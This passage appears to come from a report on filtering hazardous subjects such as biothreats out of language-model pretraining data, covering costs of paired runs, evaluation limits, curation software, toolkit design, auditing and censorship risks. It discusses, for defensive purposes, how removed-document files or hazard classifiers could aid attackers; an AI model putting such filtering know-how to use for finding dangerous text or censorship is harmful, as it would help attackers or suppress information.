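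Labs can get some of this information with less compute. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web text with five runs of each, but only for models with 400 million parameters. The worst run with one method beat the best run with the other. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds at 3 billion parameters for only the comparison that mattered most to its conclusions. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests measuring how much scores vary between the last few saved copies of a model during one run. This requires no extra training, but it may not reveal that the run as a whole settled at an unusually high or low score.

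Repeated runs also can't make up for a small test. As Wang points out, every run answers the same questions, so more runs don't reduce the chance error from the choice of questions.

### What a paired experiment costs

At the usual six operations per parameter for each token, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (500 × 10⁹) = 2.1 × 10²² operations

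O'Brien and colleagues measured 558 trillion operations per second on each H100. However, their program repeated some calculations to save memory, so it used 8.32 operations per parameter and token instead of 6. The useful speed was therefore 558 × 6 ÷ 8.32, or about 402 trillion. At $4 an hour, the price that Maiwald and colleagues assumed in October 2026, one run costs:

2.1 × 10²² ÷ (402 × 10¹²) ≈ 52 million seconds ≈ 14,500 hours ≈ $58,000

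A pair costs about $116,000, before any spending on experts, the filter or failed runs.

A participant in the online discussion of Wei's account of Anthropic's experiments estimated that a run with 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. At the speed above, that implies a price of about $1.60 an hour for each H100. At $4 an hour, $20,000 buys 5,000 hours, and to finish the run in that time each H100 would have to exceed its stated maximum of 989 trillion operations per second. The estimate could still be right for a company that has newer hardware or owns cheap processors, but someone renting H100s today can expect to pay about two and a half times as much.

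A test with three unfiltered runs, three at the main threshold, one at each of two other thresholds and two with random removal would cost about $580,000. By the same formula, a run with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens costs about $330, although the actual cost would usually be higher because small models tend to keep processors less busy. A developer could therefore test thresholds, replacement data and random removal on small models, measuring how well each model predicts text, and use large runs only to repeat the main comparison.

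### What multiple-choice tests miss

Even a large, clear drop in a model's WMDP-Bio score is weak evidence of how much less the model would help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues note that the test measures factual knowledge, while causing harm may also require interpreting images and using tools. Each multiple-choice question also lists the right answer among its options, so the model only has to recognise it. An attacker would need the model to work out what to ask, write a complete plan and notice when a step had failed.

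Written answers are a modest improvement, because the model gets no options to choose from. Experts could also write questions about why a procedure failed, which are harder to answer with memorised facts. In an agent-style test, the model gets tools and a long, harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, and the score depends on how many stages it completes.

Trials with people come closest to measuring how much a model really helps, but they are usually small. Suppose ten people use the filtered model, ten use the unfiltered one, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between the groups then has a standard error of about 9 points, so only a gap of at least about 18 points could be clearly distinguished from chance. Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4 found a gap of 38 points between people with the model and people without it. The gap between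 two versions of the same model would probably be much smaller.

A more basic problem with agent-style tests is that models cheap enough to train in pairs are usually too weak for long tasks, while models capable of those tasks are too expensive to pretrain twice. One compromise is to filter only the later training of a capable model, as Moonshot did, but that doesn't test a filter applied from the start. Another is to train a capable filtered model further on the removed text and use the result in place of an unfiltered twin. In *Deep Ignorance*, such training did not fully restore the missing knowledge, so this comparison would probably understate the filter's effect.

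Someone also has to hold the more realistic tests privately, because published questions about dangerous work can help attackers and might end up in the training text of later models. Even the papers related to WMDP's biosecurity questions are available only to people who register. More hazardous tests are better left with organisations that have experts and secure systems, such as government institutes, specialist laboratories and the safety teams of large developers. A university group or small company could then submit a model to one of them and receive only the scores.

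It also helps if the holder is independent of the filter's developers. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on papers from the collection behind the WMDP questions, so the filter may work less well on threats that those papers don't cover. An outside institute could write its questions from other sources and keep them from the developer. However, fewer people can look for mistakes in a secret test. Because the WMDP-Bio questions are public, O'Brien and colleagues could discover how often the longest answer is the correct one. A private test would need a second institute to check it for similar flaws.

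## What a usable filtering toolkit would need

Nearly every team described so far built its own filter, although much of the underlying software is free. A developer who wants to keep a dangerous subject out of a model can download programs that clean trillions of tokens, but still has to define the subject, collect labelled examples and test whether the filter worked.

### What the existing software does

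Hugging Face's *DataTrove* includes a script that reproduces all of FineWeb. Users build a pipeline from ready-made blocks that read documents, extract text, apply filters, remove duplicates and save the results. In version 0.9.0, a filter either passes each document on or rejects it. The program counts the rejected documents, and users can save them to a separate file. Another block runs a language model on each document, which a developer could use to label or rewrite text. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of datatrove*, earlier versions added removal of personal information and the ability to apply fastText classifiers to single sentences or paragraphs.

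NVIDIA's NeMo Curator does similar work on graphics processors. NVIDIA lists more than 30 rule-based filters for text, along with classifiers for subject area, quality, safety and type of content. The *NeMo Curator Release Notes* for version 26.04 describe document counts for each pipeline stage, which help users choose thresholds.

NeMo Curator may also avoid leaving processors idle, which apparently slowed the *Deep Ignorance* filter. In an example from NVIDIA, 1,000 questions go through a language-identification model, a tokeniser and a larger model on one graphics processor. This takes about 13,000 seconds when the questions are handled one at a time, but about 1,000 seconds when all three stages run at once with ten copies of the slowest stage.

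*Data-Juicer 2.0* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with more than 100 operations for text, images, video and audio. The system's developers say they have also added more than 20 operations for post-training data. Since February 2026, the system has been able to record which samples a step changed, even when many machines share the work.

In the Allen Institute for AI's Dolma toolkit, one program writes scores to files stored beside the documents, and another uses the scores to decide what to keep. A developer can therefore change a threshold without running the classifier again.

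Two research teams have released code for filtering particular subjects. O'Brien and colleagues also released their evaluation code, and their design lets a developer use more or fewer filtering stages for different parts of the data. Rathi and Radford's code filters tokens. Because models divide text into tokens differently, they had to convert their labels from Gemma's tokens to those of their own models, marking a whole token as medical if the label covered any part of it. A toolkit for many developers should store labels by character position instead, so that each developer can convert them to their own model's tokens.

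No public package appears to combine this machinery with a written target, difficult examples and tests on trained models. None of the classifiers listed in NVIDIA's release notes targets a single hazard such as biothreats. NVIDIA's Aegis safety classifier builds on Llama Guard, which Meta made to screen chatbot conversations. The filters described in NVIDIA's *Code Filtering* mainly detect poor-quality code, boilerplate and text mislabelled as code.

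### The parts of a toolkit

A toolkit needs a written definition of its target, because people who label text without one will disagree about difficult cases. Suppose a developer practises filtering on medicine, a harmless subject. The definition would need to specify whether medicine includes veterinary advice, a novel set in a hospital, a news report about drug prices and the chemistry of a painkiller. It should also give a reason for each answer, so that labellers can apply the same reasoning to cases it doesn't cover.

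The harmless examples used to train a classifier matter as much as the unwanted ones. A classifier trained only on dangerous papers and random web pages may flag anything scientific. The most useful harmless examples are texts that a filter is likely to confuse with the target, such as ordinary biology papers or articles about the economic effects of a pandemic. Developers can find more of them by running an early version of the filter, having experts read what it removed, and adding the harmless texts it wrongly removed to the next round of training.

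When a first stage that uses little compute comes before the classifier, the classifier can't catch what that stage misses. If a keyword list catches 98% of the unwanted papers, as the one in *Deep Ignorance* did in a test, and a classifier catches 95% of those, the two stages catch 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%. The toolkit should also send the classifier a small random sample of the documents that the keyword list did not flag, to estimate how much the list misses. A further stage could refer uncertain cases to a large language model or an expert. Developers should test each added stage by training models, because Anthropic's filter got worse when the company added a classifier with a higher F1 score.

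The developer then has to choose what to do with the flagged text:

- **Drop** the document if most of it concerns the target.
- **Mask** the unwanted words if the rest is useful.
- **Replace** the text with approved material of a similar kind, or with a rewritten version.
- **Tag** the text and keep it, for use with methods such as GRAM that send it to a removable part of the model.

Masking works only if the training program supports it. NeMo Curator can already write the token files that NVIDIA's training software reads, but for masking it would also need to write a matching file that marks which tokens to ignore. If the toolkit saves its scores and the positions of unwanted passages, a developer can try several of these actions without classifying the text again.

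For every decision, the toolkit should record the document's source and score, the action taken, and the versions of the definition and software. An ordinary update can change what a pipeline removes. In version 26.04, for example, NVIDIA replaced the default model that NeMo Curator uses to find documents with similar meanings, so the same pipeline may now identify a different set of documents as duplicates. Developers also need to protect old logs. Hugging Face warns that reusing a DataTrove log folder for another job overwrites the earlier statistics.

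Reviewers should read random samples of removed and kept text from each source and language, because a source can lose nearly all its text even when the average removal rate is low.

The toolkit should also come with tests. Each new version should run on a fixed set of labelled documents, and its maintainers should explain every filtering decision that changed from the previous version. A developer could test a practice filter for medicine by planting medical pages in the collection as web text, scans, code comments and translations, then counting how many the filter catches in each form. Ready-made scripts for training small paired models would make the rest of the test plan described earlier easier to carry out.

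### Material that a web-text filter misses

A filter that works on English web pages may work poorly on other training material.

| Material | Why an ordinary filter fails | What the toolkit needs |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | Code may contain few of the listed keywords, and code for attack and defence can look alike | A separate classifier that also sees comments, file names and the project's description |
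| Scanned documents | One misread letter can hide a keyword, and a diagram may contain no searchable text | A classifier trained on badly transcribed text, and a way to examine images |
| Other languages | An English keyword list lets most foreign text through | Keywords, labelled examples and measured error rates for each language |
| Synthetic text | It does not exist when the filter first runs, and rewriting can remove keywords but keep the facts | Another pass over everything a model generates for training |
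| Reinforcement-learning tasks | The skill depends on what the scoring program rewards | One record containing the instruction, software, scoring program and successful attempts |

Existing software can handle some of this material. NeMo Curator 26.04 can turn PDF pages into images and have a model transcribe them, and it includes a classifier that identifies the subject of text in several languages. Both NeMo Curator and DataTrove can generate synthetic text, so a developer could add a filter directly after that step.

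Reinforcement-learning tasks fit less well into DataTrove's format, which treats each document as a piece of text with an identifier and some extra fields. A developer could store a task this way, but an ordinary text filter would probably check only the instruction and not a scoring program in the extra fields.

### The cost at frontier scale

Suppose a developer runs a classifier with 400 million parameters, about the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*, on 15 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes:

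2 × (400 × 10⁶) × (15 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²² operations

If a keyword search sends only 8% of the text to the classifier, the figure falls to 9.6 × 10²⁰. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters (those it uses for each token) on the same text takes six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

The table also includes a classifier with 70 billion parameters, the same size as the Llama model that labelled web pages for *Deep Ignorance*. The prices assume the same processor speed and $4 hourly rate as the earlier estimate for paired runs.

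| Classifier parameters | Text it reads | Operations | Share of training | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | All | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.13% | $33,000 |
| 400 million | 8% | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.011% | $2,700 |
| 70 billion | All | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 23% | $5.8 million |
| 70 billion | 8% | 1.7 × 10²³ | 1.9% | $460,000 |

Training the model would cost about $25 million. With the small classifier, the keyword search saves only about $30,000, so a frontier developer could reasonably skip it rather than miss the documents it fails to flag. With the large classifier, it saves more than $5 million. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the 8% comes from a count of documents, and long documents are more likely to contain two of the listed terms.

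The prices also assume that the classifier keeps its processors as busy as training does. The *Deep Ignorance* filter used 2,880 processor-hours for about 550 billion tokens. At that rate, filtering 15 trillion tokens would take about 79,000 processor-hours and cost $314,000, or 1.3% of the price of training. A company that can train such a model could still afford this.

Filtering for several subjects would take only slightly more computing than filtering for one if a single network had a separate output for each subject. Ten separate small classifiers would take ten times as much. Expert work may well cost more than the computing. Producing the WMDP datasets and questions, for example, cost about six times as much as running the small classifier on all the text would.

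### Working with confidential data

AI developers usually treat their training data as a trade secret, and it may contain licensed or personal material. Few would send it to an outside service, so the toolkit has to run on their own machines. The toolkit's maintainers would then rarely see its mistakes. Developers could send them error rates and artificial examples of common mistakes, which would reveal little about the data.

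The toolkit's output is hazardous. A file of removed documents would give an attacker ready-made material for fine-tuning. A list of web addresses could be nearly as useful, because many of the pages are still public. The developer should replace each address with a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. If the toolkit used an ordinary hash, an attacker could recover many of the addresses by hashing every address in Common Crawl and looking for matches. The toolkit should save removed text only if the developer asks it to, and reviewers should read their samples on a secure system.

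A good classifier creates a similar risk, because someone could use it to find dangerous text. By the estimate above, searching 15 trillion tokens would cost $33,000 or less. The maintainers could publish the general software with a classifier for a harmless subject, and share the classifiers, keywords and examples for dangerous subjects only with vetted developers. This would make the work harder for small companies and academics, who would have to apply for access.

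Child-abuse images need even tighter control. Organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation keep lists of hashes of known images, which let a company recognise a copy without holding the original, and share them only with approved organisations. A public toolkit could include the matching program but not the list, and it could not include real test images, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. The maintainers would have to test the program with harmless pictures and let each approved developer connect it to the list.

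### Who could maintain and audit it

Users of outside software depend on its maintainers' priorities. When NVIDIA moved NeMo Curator to a new computing framework in 2025, its tools for removing personal information had not yet been updated in release 25.09. NVIDIA will no longer publish new container images (ready-to-run copies of the software), according to its *Release Notes for NeMo Curator 26.09*, although it still releases the source code. Such changes are normal, but a developer who relies on a filter for safety needs advance warning and a working older version. The classifiers also need new examples as scientific terms and methods change.

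Companies such as Hugging Face and NVIDIA could maintain the general software, as they do now. A government institute would be better suited to maintain the hazardous parts, because it can employ experts with security clearance. The UK AI Security Institute has relevant experience from *Deep Ignorance*. An industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum could also do the work, but its members would then be setting the standard for their own models.

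A different organisation should audit the results. Its staff could visit a developer, run a fixed version of the filter on randomly chosen files and compare the decisions with the logs. This would not prove the developer trained the model on those files. The training program could record a hash of each file it reads so auditors could check for a match, but a dishonest developer might still add unrecorded data. Auditors would therefore also need to test the finished model.

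The European Union's AI Act already requires some of the necessary records. Developers of general-purpose models must document where their training data came from and how they selected, cleaned and filtered it. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk.

The code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, does not say which subjects a data filter should remove or how accurate it must be. Developers who sign its safety chapter must describe their safeguards and their limits to the AI Office. A toolkit's logs could supply much of this information, but the public would not see most of it.

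### The same tools in a censor's hands

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that people who develop alignment methods, the techniques for making a model behave as intended, are unintentionally equipping censors. The methods work for any purpose. A pipeline that removes text about weapons can remove text about a massacre if someone changes the labelled examples, so it matters a great deal who defines what the pipeline should remove.

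Ball and Hackemann describe pretraining filters as the form of control that changes a model most fundamentally. Filtering is attractive for keeping weapons knowledge out of models because it resists jailbreaks and fine-tuning, but that resistance would also help a government hide a protest. Users might not notice the gap. They can tell from a refusal that a model is withholding something, but a filtered model may give a fluent wrong answer, as Rathi and Radford's models did when asked health questions.

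According to a 2024 Financial Times report cited by Ball and Hackemann, Chinese AI companies already filter out "problematic" information and compile keywords that violate "core socialist values". China's internet regulator reportedly also requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model's answers are safe, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A safety toolkit also needs keywords, labelled examples and tests.

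Censorship can also spread to models whose developers never intended it. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that Western models censor themselves when people write to them in simplified Chinese, and attribute this to the Chinese government's influence on the available training text. This matters more as more people rely on AI for information. In a survey of six countries, the share of people using generative AI weekly rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

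Filtering before training is hard to misuse for now because it takes expertise, a lot of computing power and control of the whole training process. A toolkit would reduce the expertise required. If many developers adopted the same definitions, one bad decision could also remove a subject from many models.

A toolkit would make it easier for censors to build the trained classifiers they need to remove a viewpoint, though Ball and Hackemann cite Anthropic's weapons filter as a sign that such classifiers are already becoming more accessible. Defenders of a toolkit can reply that censors hardly need the help, because the general software is already public and a government can simply ban a model. Ball and Hackemann also note that keyword lists and blocked websites are enough to remove specific facts or historical events.

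Publishing the target definition would let people object to it before training begins and notice if it later expands. The developer could name the excluded subjects without publishing the search terms. In a definition for weapons, the developer could also promise to retain the history of chemical warfare, reporting on arms control and criticism of governments' weapons programmes. Outsiders could then question the filtered model about these subjects to check whether the developer had kept the promise.

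Auditors could compare the public definition with the confidential examples and the removed text. Ball and Hackemann support giving independent auditors more access, but they acknowledge that this doesn't help when the government is the censor or the company is beyond the law's reach. For those cases, they propose standard tests of political bias and missing information that anyone can run on a finished model. Existing tests mostly cover one country or a narrow range of subjects. Ball and Hackemann also want competition among models, so that people have an alternative if one model withholds information. Developers could support that competition by sharing filtering software without all adopting the same definitions.

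Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because they consider it necessary to prevent serious harm. Their argument supports limiting a toolkit more than abandoning it. Maintainers can refuse to supply political classifiers and can restrict the official targets to narrow, published subjects, but they can't stop someone from training a new classifier with the public software. Published definitions and audits will protect people mainly in countries where courts or regulators can enforce them.
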